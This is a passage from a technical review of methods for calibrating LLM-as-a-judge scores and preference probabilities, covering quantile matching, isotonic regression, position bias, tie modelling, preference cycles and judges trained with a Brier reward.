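*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the two summaries for four judges on two sets of human preferences. The mean predicted the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing out their reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

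Most of the gain from using the mean score instead of the most likely score came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. The mean was about 70% accurate on these pairs. A finer scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most likely scores were tied on 20% of pairs when it scored from 1 to 99.

The mean of the score distribution is less useful if the judge reasons in writing before it gives a score. The reasoning settles on one line of argument, and nearly all the probability then falls on one or two scores. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the distribution's standard deviation from 10% of the scale's range to 4%. Llama's accuracy with the mean was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

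Girrbach and colleagues also tested the mean and found that it matched ordinary ten-point scoring on pairs or beat it by up to five percentage points. The mean also gives the same score every time, because it doesn't depend on random sampling. One specialized judge, Prometheus, failed because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a number.

These tests on pairs show that the mean ranks answers better, but they don't show that it matches human ratings. If a judge's whole distribution is one level too high, its mean is also one level too high.

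### Confidence that takes distance into account

The probabilities for the other scores can also help estimate confidence. A judge that hesitates between 4 and 5 is in a better position than one that hesitates between 4 and 1, but ordinary confidence in the 4 may be the same in both cases. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, propose a formula that separates the two. The judge first states a confidence Cᵢ for every possible score i. If E is the score with the highest confidence,

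adjusted confidence = Σ Cᵢ·wᵢ / Σ Cᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (1 + |i − E|)

The chosen score has a weight of 1, its neighbors 1/2, scores two away 1/3, and so on. Suppose a judge chooses 4 and gives the scores from 1 to 5 confidences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, which don't sum to 1 because it assesses each score separately. Its confidence in the 4 falls from 0.9 to 0.67. If the confidences for 1 and 3 were swapped, it would fall to 0.62.

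The weights are fixed in advance, so the method needs no labels, but the result is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Suppose the judge reports a perfectly calibrated distribution of (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) over scores 1 to 5. A score of 4 is then exactly right half the time, but the formula gives 0.75 because it calculates expected credit, with half a point for a score that is one level off. The researchers nevertheless test the result against whether the score is exactly right.

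Their results on 314 customer conversations were mixed:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for every score | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.591 |
| With a prompt to reflect first | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.697 |
| With reflection and distance weights | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.740 |

Reflection made the judge better at separating right scores from wrong ones but worsened its calibration. The distance weights then brought ECE nearly back to its starting value, but not below it. On the same conversations, a simpler prompt that asked for one confidence after reflection had an ECE of 0.080, although Bodhwani and colleagues think unbalanced labels made that figure misleadingly low. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot responses, the full method did best on average by every measure.

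### Quantile matching step by step

Correcting an offset requires a different method that changes the scores themselves. Quantile matching replaces each judge score with the human score that has the same rank. Exam boards do something similar when they compare marks from two versions of a test. If 60% of candidates get 40 or less on one version and 60% get 45 or less on the other, they treat a 40 on the first as equivalent to a 45 on the second.

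Here are the scores that a judge and human raters gave to the same ten answers:

| Score | Judge: number of answers | Judge: share at or below | People: number of answers | People: share at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

To correct a 4 from the judge:

1. Find its cumulative share in the judge's column, which is 0.6.
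2. Find the lowest human score whose cumulative share is at least 0.6, which is 3.
3. Replace the judge's 4 with a 3.

In the same way, a 3 becomes a 2, and a 5 stays a 5. In symbols, if F_J and F_H are the cumulative shares for the judge and for people, the corrected score is

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

This formula can shift and stretch a judge's scores, but it can't separate answers that share the judge's highest score. That score always has a cumulative share of 1.0, so it always becomes the highest human score in the sample. In the example, the judge gave four answers a 5 and people gave a 5 to only one, but all four keep their 5.

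Subasic and colleagues describe a second version that helps with this by using the judge's whole score distribution. An answer with a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 would get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 under the map above, below an answer that the judge was certain deserved a 5. (In practice, the map would also be refitted on the full distributions.)

### Matching the distribution or the individual scores

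Quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which judge score. Isotonic regression uses these pairs and replaces each judge score with the mean human rating of the answers that got it, merging levels where needed. Suppose the ten answers pair up like this:

| Judge's score | People's scores for those answers | Quantile matching | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 4 | 2 | 3 |
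| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 3.75 |

The judge's raw scores are off by 1.1 points on average. Quantile matching reduces this error to 0.9 and isotonic regression reduces it to 0.7. But quantile matching comes closer to the overall human distribution, with an earth mover's distance of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for isotonic regression and 0.9 for the raw scores. Isotonic regression gets the average exactly right, at 3.3, but compresses ratings that ran from 2 to 5 into a range from 3 to 3.75.

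The compression gets worse as the judge gets less accurate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the human ratings and ρ the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs. If the relationship is linear, predicting the mean human rating gives corrected scores with a standard deviation of ρσ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the spread. Quantile matching keeps the full spread and pays for it with larger errors on individual items:

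| Correction | Mean squared error | With ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the mean rating for each judge score | σ²(1 − ρ²) | 0.75σ² |
| Matching the human distribution | 2σ²(1 − ρ) | σ² |
| Giving every answer the average human rating | σ² | σ² |

When the correlation is 0.5, quantile matching has the same squared error as ignoring the judge and giving every answer the same score. Below 0.5, its error is larger.

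Even random scores can pass a test that compares only the overall distributions of scores. If people use the scores from 1 to 5 equally often and a judge picks one of the five at random, the two distributions are identical and the earth mover's distance is zero. The judge is still off by 1.6 points on average, while a judge that always gives 3 would be off by 1.2.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that a correction needs three separate tests: whether it recovers the average rating, whether it gets individual items right, and whether it reproduces the shape of the distribution. A constant score equal to the human average passes the first test and fails the others. Morandi also warns that matching distributions could give a low corrected score to an item that the judge rated highly. Quantile matching never reverses the judge's order, so it can't put such an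 item below one that the judge rated lower. But it does stretch a poor ranking over the whole human scale, which makes the scores look more informative than they are.

### A comparison of 17 corrections

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point human ratings. Two of these were HelpSteer2 and FLASK. The others were SummEval (summaries of news articles), UPHELD (replies in longer conversations) and BiGGen Bench, which covers nine capabilities such as planning and tool use. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The researchers reserved 30% of the data for testing, and reported medians over all combinations of dataset, rated quality and judge:

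| Method | Absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching on full distributions | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |
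| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

The figures for raw scores are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper. Median scaling, which stretches or shrinks the judge's scores around their median, is the weakest method on all three measures.

The results partly fit the theory. The two versions of quantile matching had the smallest earth mover's distances of all 17 methods. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and linear regression brought individual scores closer to people's, but left the distribution of scores no closer or made it worse. Isotonic scores are therefore poorly suited to estimating what share of answers people would rate 1 or 2.

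Quantile matching also beat isotonic regression on absolute error, which is more surprising. With unlimited labels, the correction that minimizes absolute error is the median human rating at each judge score, and finding it requires pairs of judge scores and human ratings, which quantile matching does not use. Isotonic regression estimates the mean instead of the median, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison may also have favored quantile matching, because the plots show each method at its best point on the test items. Quantile matching updates after every label, so it has many points from which the best can be picked, whereas isotonic regression is fitted once. When results were summarized by averages rather than medians, the lead was small, with an error of 0.61 for quantile matching and 0.63 for the best method fitted once on all the labels.

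The methods changed the judges' scores, but none of them improved the judges' ranking of answers. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. This was expected for methods that can't change the order of answers, but the other methods didn't improve it either.

The correlation is also close to 0.5, the point at which quantile matching does no better than a constant score. The formula above is for squared error and ordinary correlation, so it doesn't apply exactly here. But none of the 17 methods is a constant score, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement from 0.77 to 0.53 comes from information about individual answers and how much from removing the offset.

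### Isotonic regression in a hospital study

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used isotonic regression where human scores were expensive. They tested ten models on the records of patients at a public hospital in South Africa. Scoring every diagnosis required more than 10,000 evaluations, so a jury of three LLMs did most of the scoring. The jury scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, clinical reasoning and patient safety.

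Panels of two specialists scored 330 of the diagnoses. The jury was about one point stricter than the panels on average. The researchers fitted 12 isotonic maps, one for each jury member on each of the four qualities. This removed the average offset on the 330 diagnoses, as isotonic regression always does on the data used to fit it. There could still be an offset on new diagnoses.

The correction also narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems under test from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the scale's upper limit, since the correction raised all the scores but none could go above 5.

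Two other effects probably contributed. Adding a point to every score shrinks percentage differences even if no score reaches the maximum. For example, 2.5 is 29% below 3.5, but 3.5 is only 22% below 4.5. Isotonic regression also pulls scores towards the average when the judge and the raters don't fully agree. The jury's rank correlation with the panels was 0.68 for accuracy and 0.52 for safety, low enough for this to matter. GPT-5.1 came first before and after the correction, but the size of its lead depends on whether one uses the original or corrected scores.

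The specialists' scores were noisy too. When a second panel rescored 30 of the diagnoses, its accuracy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the first panel's. Thirty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but if experts disagree with each other, a judge can't closely match their individual ratings.

### Straight lines, curves and particular biases

Morandi asks how flexible a correction should be. The simplest is a straight line,

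corrected score = α + β × judge's score

where α corrects the offset and β stretches or compresses the scale. With 100 labels, the fitted line was 1.10 + 0.86j, which turns a 3 into 3.68. The alternative was a small neural network that can learn a curve. Both had to correct a simulated judge, which Morandi built by distorting GPT-4's scores so that they were too low, too close together and slightly curved. GPT-4's original scores took the place of human ratings. These are the results on 200 test items:

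| Correction | Labels | Error in the average | Absolute error per item | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

A hundred labels were enough to remove nearly all of the offset. The network kept improving with another 1,400, but the straight line did not, because it has only two coefficients and can't fit a curve.

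Morandi recommends the line for small samples because it matched the shape of the distribution better than the network did with 100 labels. That advantage comes from a single run. Morandi repeated the test with 50 random splits for the line, but not for the network. The line's average KL divergence was 0.060, about the same as the network's 0.058 in the single run.

The network's advantage with 1,500 labels may also depend on the curve that Morandi built into the simulated judge. Subasic and colleagues compared methods on real judges and human ratings, and a correction modelled on Morandi's network had the same median absolute error as linear regression, 0.55. A straight line is probably enough unless a plot of the labelled sample shows a clear curve.

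A map from score to score treats all answers with the same score alike. But a judge may be too harsh on long answers and too generous to short ones, and then no such map can fix both. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, add features of the answer to the correction. They assume that every answer has a latent quality Z in the eyes of human raters, and that the judge responds to a distorted version of it:

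Z_judge = β·Z + γ·x

Here x is a feature such as length, and γ is the judge's bias for or against it. The researchers calculate Z_judge from the judge's probabilities for each score, then use human labels to estimate β, γ and a set of thresholds α₁ < α₂ < …, such that

P(human rating is at most level k) = σ(αₖ − Z)

If γ is −0.4 and an answer's length is one standard deviation above average, the correction adds 0.4 to Z_judge before dividing by β. The result is a probability for each possible human rating rather than a single corrected score, so researchers can check calibration separately for each rating.

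On BiGGen Bench, all six judges had a negative γ for length, from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for GPT-4.1-nano. Other things being equal, they favored long answers less than people did. This contradicts the common belief that LLM judges favor long answers. Morandi had built that belief into the simulated judge as a bonus for wordiness. The estimates are associations and don't prove that length caused the difference, but they are a good reason to measure a judge's biases before correcting them. Maia Polo and colleagues also found that the largest improvements came from β and the thresholds, without any features.

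### How many labels a correction needs

A simple correction needs few labels. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted theirs on samples of 20 to 320 human ratings, and it consistently beat the raw probabilities on accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy (the average logarithmic score). Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 labels gave a median error about 2% higher than using all of them, and stopping after 200 made almost no difference. These fixed limits worked better than five rules for detecting when the correction had stopped improving. For methods fitted in one go, increasing the sample from 10% to 100% of the available labels lowered the error by only 4.3%.

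A good correction can make a cheaper judge nearly as accurate as an expensive one. Before correction, GPT-OSS-20B's average error was about 0.14 points larger than GPT-5's. After correction, it was 0.023 points larger, averaged over all methods. But the gap for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B grew from 0.082 to 0.197. Up to 20% of that model's outputs were unreadable, which may have distorted the result.

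More labels don't help if a single map from judge scores to human ratings has to cover tasks that need different corrections. If a judge scores planning tasks a point too low and tool-use tasks a point too high, a map fitted on equal numbers of both might change nothing, because the two errors cancel out.

BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own scoring rubric, was the hardest dataset for Subasic and colleagues. No method met their target on it, which was an average error within 5% of 0.65. The target was the same for all datasets, so a correction could greatly improve on the raw scores and still miss it. Maia Polo and colleagues improved on the raw judges on the same benchmark, using items outside the labelled sample as the test.

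The usual remedy is to fit separate maps. Subasic and colleagues recommend one for each task or quality, and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes fitting an isotonic map for each judge within each dataset. Each task, quality or dataset then needs its own human ratings. At 100 ratings per capability, separate maps for BiGGen Bench's nine capabilities would take 900 ratings. A new judge would need its own maps, but they could be fitted to the same ratings.

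## Experiments on preference probabilities

A judge that scores every answer a point too high can still choose correctly between two answers, because the offset cancels out. But in a comparison, the judge's choice may depend on which answer it reads first. If the prompt allows ties, the result also depends on how close the answers must be for the judge to call a tie. With three or more answers, the judge's choices can contradict each other, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

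### How often the order changes the choice

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test is to show the judge the same pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the answer in the same position both times, its verdict depended on position.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Four models wrote the summaries, and each of four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

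The layout also changed the direction of the position bias. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A correction for position bias fitted under one layout can therefore make the bias worse under another.

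Some reversals are random. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) provides a way to check whether randomness could explain them all. If a judge picks its favorite with probability p each time, regardless of order, its choices in the two orders differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In that study, 55.4% of pairs changed winner, so randomness alone can't explain the reversals.

When the reversal rate is below 50%, the direction of the reversals is more informative, because random reversals should split evenly between the two positions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 conflicts, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot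 answers, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a detectable order effect in either test condition.

LLM judges' verdicts change with the order of the answers more often when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed with the order on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six came from the same model. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 22% and 57%. These figures include random changes and changes between a tie and a preference. Human graders had rates of 15% and 33% on a sample of the questions, but a different person saw each order, so their figures also include disagreement between people.

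### Averaging over both orders

The usual correction is to ask in both orders and average. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.90 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second:

| Order | P(A better) | P(B better) |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B first | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If the developer is already sampling the judge repeatedly, averaging over both orders requires no extra samples. Dadkhahi and colleagues collected 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on each pair of translations. Taking six votes in each order instead of 12 in one lowered the absolute error from 0.58 to 0.55 for English–German and from about 0.534 to 0.527 for Chinese–English.

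But averaging over both orders distorts the size of the preference. Suppose a judge chooses by position alone 40% of the time and otherwise chooses A with probability 0.8. Its average probability of choosing A over both orders is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 instead of 0.8. *OSCAR* finds a similar effect when position bias is a constant added to the logit.

For that kind of bias, averaging the logits works better than averaging the probabilities, because the constant has opposite signs in the two orders and cancels. The logits of 0.90 and 0.40 are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average is 0.90, which converts back to a probability of 0.71, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.65. This method needs a probability from each order, because a single vote counts as a probability of 0 or 1, and the logits of both are infinite.

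Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders can't recover a preference that the judge didn't express. *Who Judges Matters* estimates that about 88% of one Gemma judge's choices followed the first position. Most of its averages would be 0.5, the same value as if the judge had good reason to believe that readers are evenly split. In the same study, discarding pairs whose verdicts reversed with the order roughly tripled the preference under investigation, but it also changed the mix of pairs and judges, so it isn't a clean solution either. Some developers instead treat disagreement between the orders as a sign of uncertainty and send those pairs to a person.

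Averaging also does not remove bias that is the same in both orders. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers had the models keep each summary to about 10% of its article's length, the figure dropped to 57%. Averaging could not have caused this drop, because swapping the summaries doesn't change which one is longer.

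### How the prompt changes the number of ties

Allowing ties may reduce position bias, since a judge that finds no difference no longer has to pick one option. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on 336 pairs of translations that human raters had judged to be tied, showing each pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With a tie option, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties. Qwen3-Next-80B's preference for the second position also disappeared, but it declared only 32 ties, and the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

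Zarei and colleagues found that the option to declare a tie made verdicts less stable in six of eight settings. With the article first, the share of pairs on which GPT-5-mini's verdict depended on the order rose from 27% to 39%. Full reversals fell to 13%, but on another 26% of pairs the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The two studies are compatible because Dadkhahi and colleagues measured the net preference for one position, while Zarei and colleagues counted every verdict that changed.

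Zarei and colleagues got the most stable results by having judges assess four qualities separately and write an analysis first, and by letting them declare a tie. Adding the analysis and the tie option to separate assessments reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. But the judges then declared a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether those ties were right.

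How often a judge declares a tie also depends on the wording of the prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues wrote three prompts that all asked which translation was better and allowed a tie:

| Judge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.4% | 21.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 24.4% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 29.6% | 32.6% |

People had judged these same 336 pairs to be tied, so Gemini missed most of the ties even at its highest tie rate. A judge's raw tie rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often readers see no difference.

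Position bias can also reduce ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a 1977 extension of Davidson's tie model that multiplies the strength of the answer shown first by e^β. If the two answers are equally strong and ν = 0.5, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increases the first answer's wins from 40% to 52%, and reduces the second's from 40% to 32% and ties from 20% to 16%.

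### From vote counts to probabilities

Dadkhahi and colleagues correct for a judge's tie habits by fitting a model to its repeated votes. Suppose the judge votes n times on a pair, with a votes for A, b votes for B and c ties. The model first computes the margin between A and B:

s = ½ ln((a + 1) / (b + 1))

It then gives each outcome a weight:

- A better: e^(βs)
- B better: e^(−βs)
- Tie: ν((c + 1) / (n + 1))^γ

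Each probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. β determines how much the margin matters, ν how common ties are in general, and γ how much the judge's own tie votes count. The researchers choose the values of β, ν and γ that minimize the ranked probability score (RPS) on a labelled sample.

The method turns the probabilities into a decision by picking the outcome with the lowest expected error. Confusing A with B counts as an error of 2, and confusing either with a tie counts as 1. Under this rule, an answer wins only if its probability is above 50%.

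A majority vote treats 5–4 and 9–0 alike. The model's weights differ between the two, as shown here with β = 1.19, γ = 0.52 and ν = 5, which are typical of the values fitted on one instruction-following task. For a 5–4 vote, s is ½ ln(6/5) = 0.091, and the weights are 1.115 for A, 0.897 for B and 1.510 for a tie. For a 9–0 vote, s is ½ ln(10) = 1.151, and the weights are 3.936 for A, 0.254 for B and 1.510 for a tie.

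| Votes for A and B | P(A better) | P(tie) | P(B better) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.316 | 0.429 | 0.255 | Tie |
| 7–2 | 0.464 | 0.391 | 0.145 | Tie |
| 9–0 | 0.690 | 0.265 | 0.045 | A |

None of the nine votes was a tie in any of these cases, but the model has learned that this judge declares too few ties. The model therefore predicts a winner only when at least eight votes agree.

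The researchers tested the method on two translation datasets and on six tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of accepted and rejected chatbot answers. The table lists the absolute errors with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, is the error of a judge that always answers "tie".

| Task | Majority vote | Vote-count model | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
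| English–German translation | 0.648 | 0.588 | 0.763 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.527 | 0.497 | 0.817 |
| Factuality | 0.647 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| Focus | 0.403 | 0.287 | 0.505 |
| Mathematics | 0.384 | 0.285 | 0.502 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.552 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Safety | 0.402 | 0.285 | 0.502 |
| Ties | 0.158 | 0.081 | 0.284 |

The model lowered the error by 6% to 9% on translation and by 25% to 49% on RewardBench 2. The larger gains are due in large part to how the researchers built the RewardBench 2 pairs. They labelled a pair a tie if both answers were accepted or both were rejected, which made ties of about half of all pairs and 72% of those in the Ties task. Two rejected answers can still differ in quality, so a judge that prefers one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

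On Factuality and on instruction following, a majority vote did worse than always answering "tie". On Factuality, the model beat that constant answer by only 0.016. Ties made up 53% of the labels there, but the majority vote declared ties on 6% of pairs and the model on about 69%. The translation results are more convincing because those labels combine six human ratings per pair.

The method needs few labeled pairs. Its error leveled off after 60 to 80, and 20 were enough to beat the majority vote. But values fitted on translation generally worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa, so each kind of task needs its own sample. The researchers report only the accuracy and absolute error of the final decisions, without an expected calibration error (ECE) or an RPS on the test pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the model makes better decisions, but not that its probabilities are calibrated.

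### Cycles and the reliability of each judge

A judge's choices form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Qian and colleagues define the cycle rate as the share of sets of three answers whose preferences form a cycle, counting any probability above 0.5 as a preference. Choosing at random would give a rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

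Published rates of cyclic preferences depend on what the researchers count. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Zarei and colleagues found at most 1.7%, but they counted only sets in which all three pairs had the same winner in both orders. In the worst case, only 117 of 800 sets qualified. Random choices would have produced about 29 cycles among those 117, but there were none, so the preferences that stay the same when the order is swapped are quite coherent.

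*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern need not be a mistake. A judge that declares a tie whenever two answers differ in strength by less than 0.5 will produce it for answers with strengths of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 when eight small open-weight judges compared how engaging chatbot replies were, but their definition should allow a rate of at most 0.40. Each conversation had six replies, which make 20 sets of three, and at most eight of these can be cycles if every pair has a single winner. The researchers probably calculated the rate before averaging the results from the two reply orders. A judge with a strong position bias can then prefer A to B in one order and B to A in the other, and the formula counts extra cycles. If so, the figure partly measures position bias.

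Contradictory preferences affect how best to rank the answers. Qian and colleagues compared "soft" Bradley–Terry fits, which use the judge's probabilities, with "hard" fits, which use only the winner of each pair. They ranked 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles on four qualities and compared the rankings with human scores. For six of the eight judges, the hard fit had the higher average rank correlation (for example, 0.361 against 0.332 with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model). When the researchers combined all eight judges, the soft fit was better, at 0.494 against 0.473, presumably because the judges' inconsistencies partly cancelled out.

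A plain combination gives every judge the same influence. The researchers' alternative adds a reliability parameter T for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ((s_A − s_B) / T_k)

If A is stronger by 1, a judge should prefer it with probability 0.88 if T = 0.5 and 0.62 if T = 2. The software fits the strengths and the values of T to the judges' own probabilities, without human labels. A judge that often contradicts itself or the common ranking gets a high T. In the equations for the strengths, each judge's disagreement with the model has a weight of 1/T, so a judge with T = 0.5 counts four times as much as one with T = 2.

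The gains over the soft fit were small. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.494 to 0.505 on the summaries and from 0.585 to about 0.60 on the chatbot replies. The learned reliability, 1/T, correlated at 0.90 with the judges' freedom from cycles on the summaries and at 0.72 with their accuracy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a bias most judges share. If six of eight judges favor long answers, the other two may look unreliable.

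They also compared the method with temperature scaling, using a separate temperature for each judge and quality. They had no separate labelled sample, so they chose the temperatures that minimized ECE on the evaluation data, which should have given temperature scaling an advantage. The results were still mixed, with the correlation rising from 0.494 to 0.502 on the summaries but slipping from 0.585 to 0.584 on the replies. This may be partly because the lowest ECE doesn't necessarily give the best ranking. They measured only rank correlation, so the experiment doesn't show which method gives better preference probabilities.

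### Cycles among near-equal answers

A cycle rate gives a 51% preference the same weight as a 99% one. Suppose a judge gives A a 51% chance of beating B, B a 51% chance of beating C, and C a 51% chance of beating A. These preferences form a cycle, but if the three answers are equally good, each probability is only one percentage point from the correct value of 50%. If the three probabilities were 90%, the cycle would be a serious error.

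Brocai and Becker (2026) make a related argument about rankings in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of a comparison's two outcomes differ by exactly the gap in strength between the answers. Reversing a choice in favor of the stronger answer therefore lowers the log-probability by 0.1 when the answers are 0.1 apart and by 3 when they are 3 apart. Reversals between near-equal answers are expected and tend to average out, while reversals between very unequal answers suggest that the judge is wrong about quality.

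They tested this with six judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. No judge produced a strict cycle when a choice that changed with the order of the two texts was counted as a tie. The judges were inconsistent mostly on close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter that were furthest apart.

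Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking correlated almost as well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 against 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90). The correlations for consistency on all pairs (0.56) and for violations of transitivity (−0.61) were not statistically significant, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

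Cycles among near-equal answers therefore seem to matter little for ranking texts of widely varying quality. They matter more when nearly all pairs are close, as on a leaderboard of the best models or when a judge chooses between several answers from one model. Calibration is also a stricter test than ranking, because a judge that gives 95% to one of two equally good answers is badly calibrated on that pair even if the errors cancel in the final ranking.

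A judge's preferences can form a cycle and still be accurate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that some cycles in models' choices come from mixing several coherent orderings. The circular reader preferences described earlier arise in the same way, and an accurate judge has to reproduce them.

### Training a judge to report preference probabilities

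The corrections described so far leave the judge unchanged, and so do linear probes trained on preferences. Li and colleagues instead trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write the probability that a randomly chosen member of a population prefers answer B.

Because human datasets with many votes per pair are scarce, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash cast all of the roughly 110,000 votes while playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment can show that a small judge learned to predict the spread of another model's role-played choices, but that spread may differ from the disagreement among real readers.

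The researchers compared two kinds of training with the same number of votes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write the observed share of votes for B on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. In reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, it saw 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The model wrote a probability p and received a reward that depended on the vote y, which was 1 for B and 0 for A:

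Brier reward = 1 − (p − y)²

A single vote gives little information about how divided the population is, but the Brier score is strictly proper, so the expected reward is still highest when p equals the true share. Output without a readable probability received a reward of 0. Another version used the logarithmic score as the reward.

The test set had 1,000 pairs with ten of Gemini's votes each. Squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of votes for B:

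| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
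| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

Training with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both models. On Gemma, however, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Brier training, and it required fitting only one number rather than training on 50,000 pairs. Temperature scaling also beat supervised fine-tuning and the logarithmic reward on both measures for Gemma. On Qwen, Brier training was clearly better than temperature scaling.

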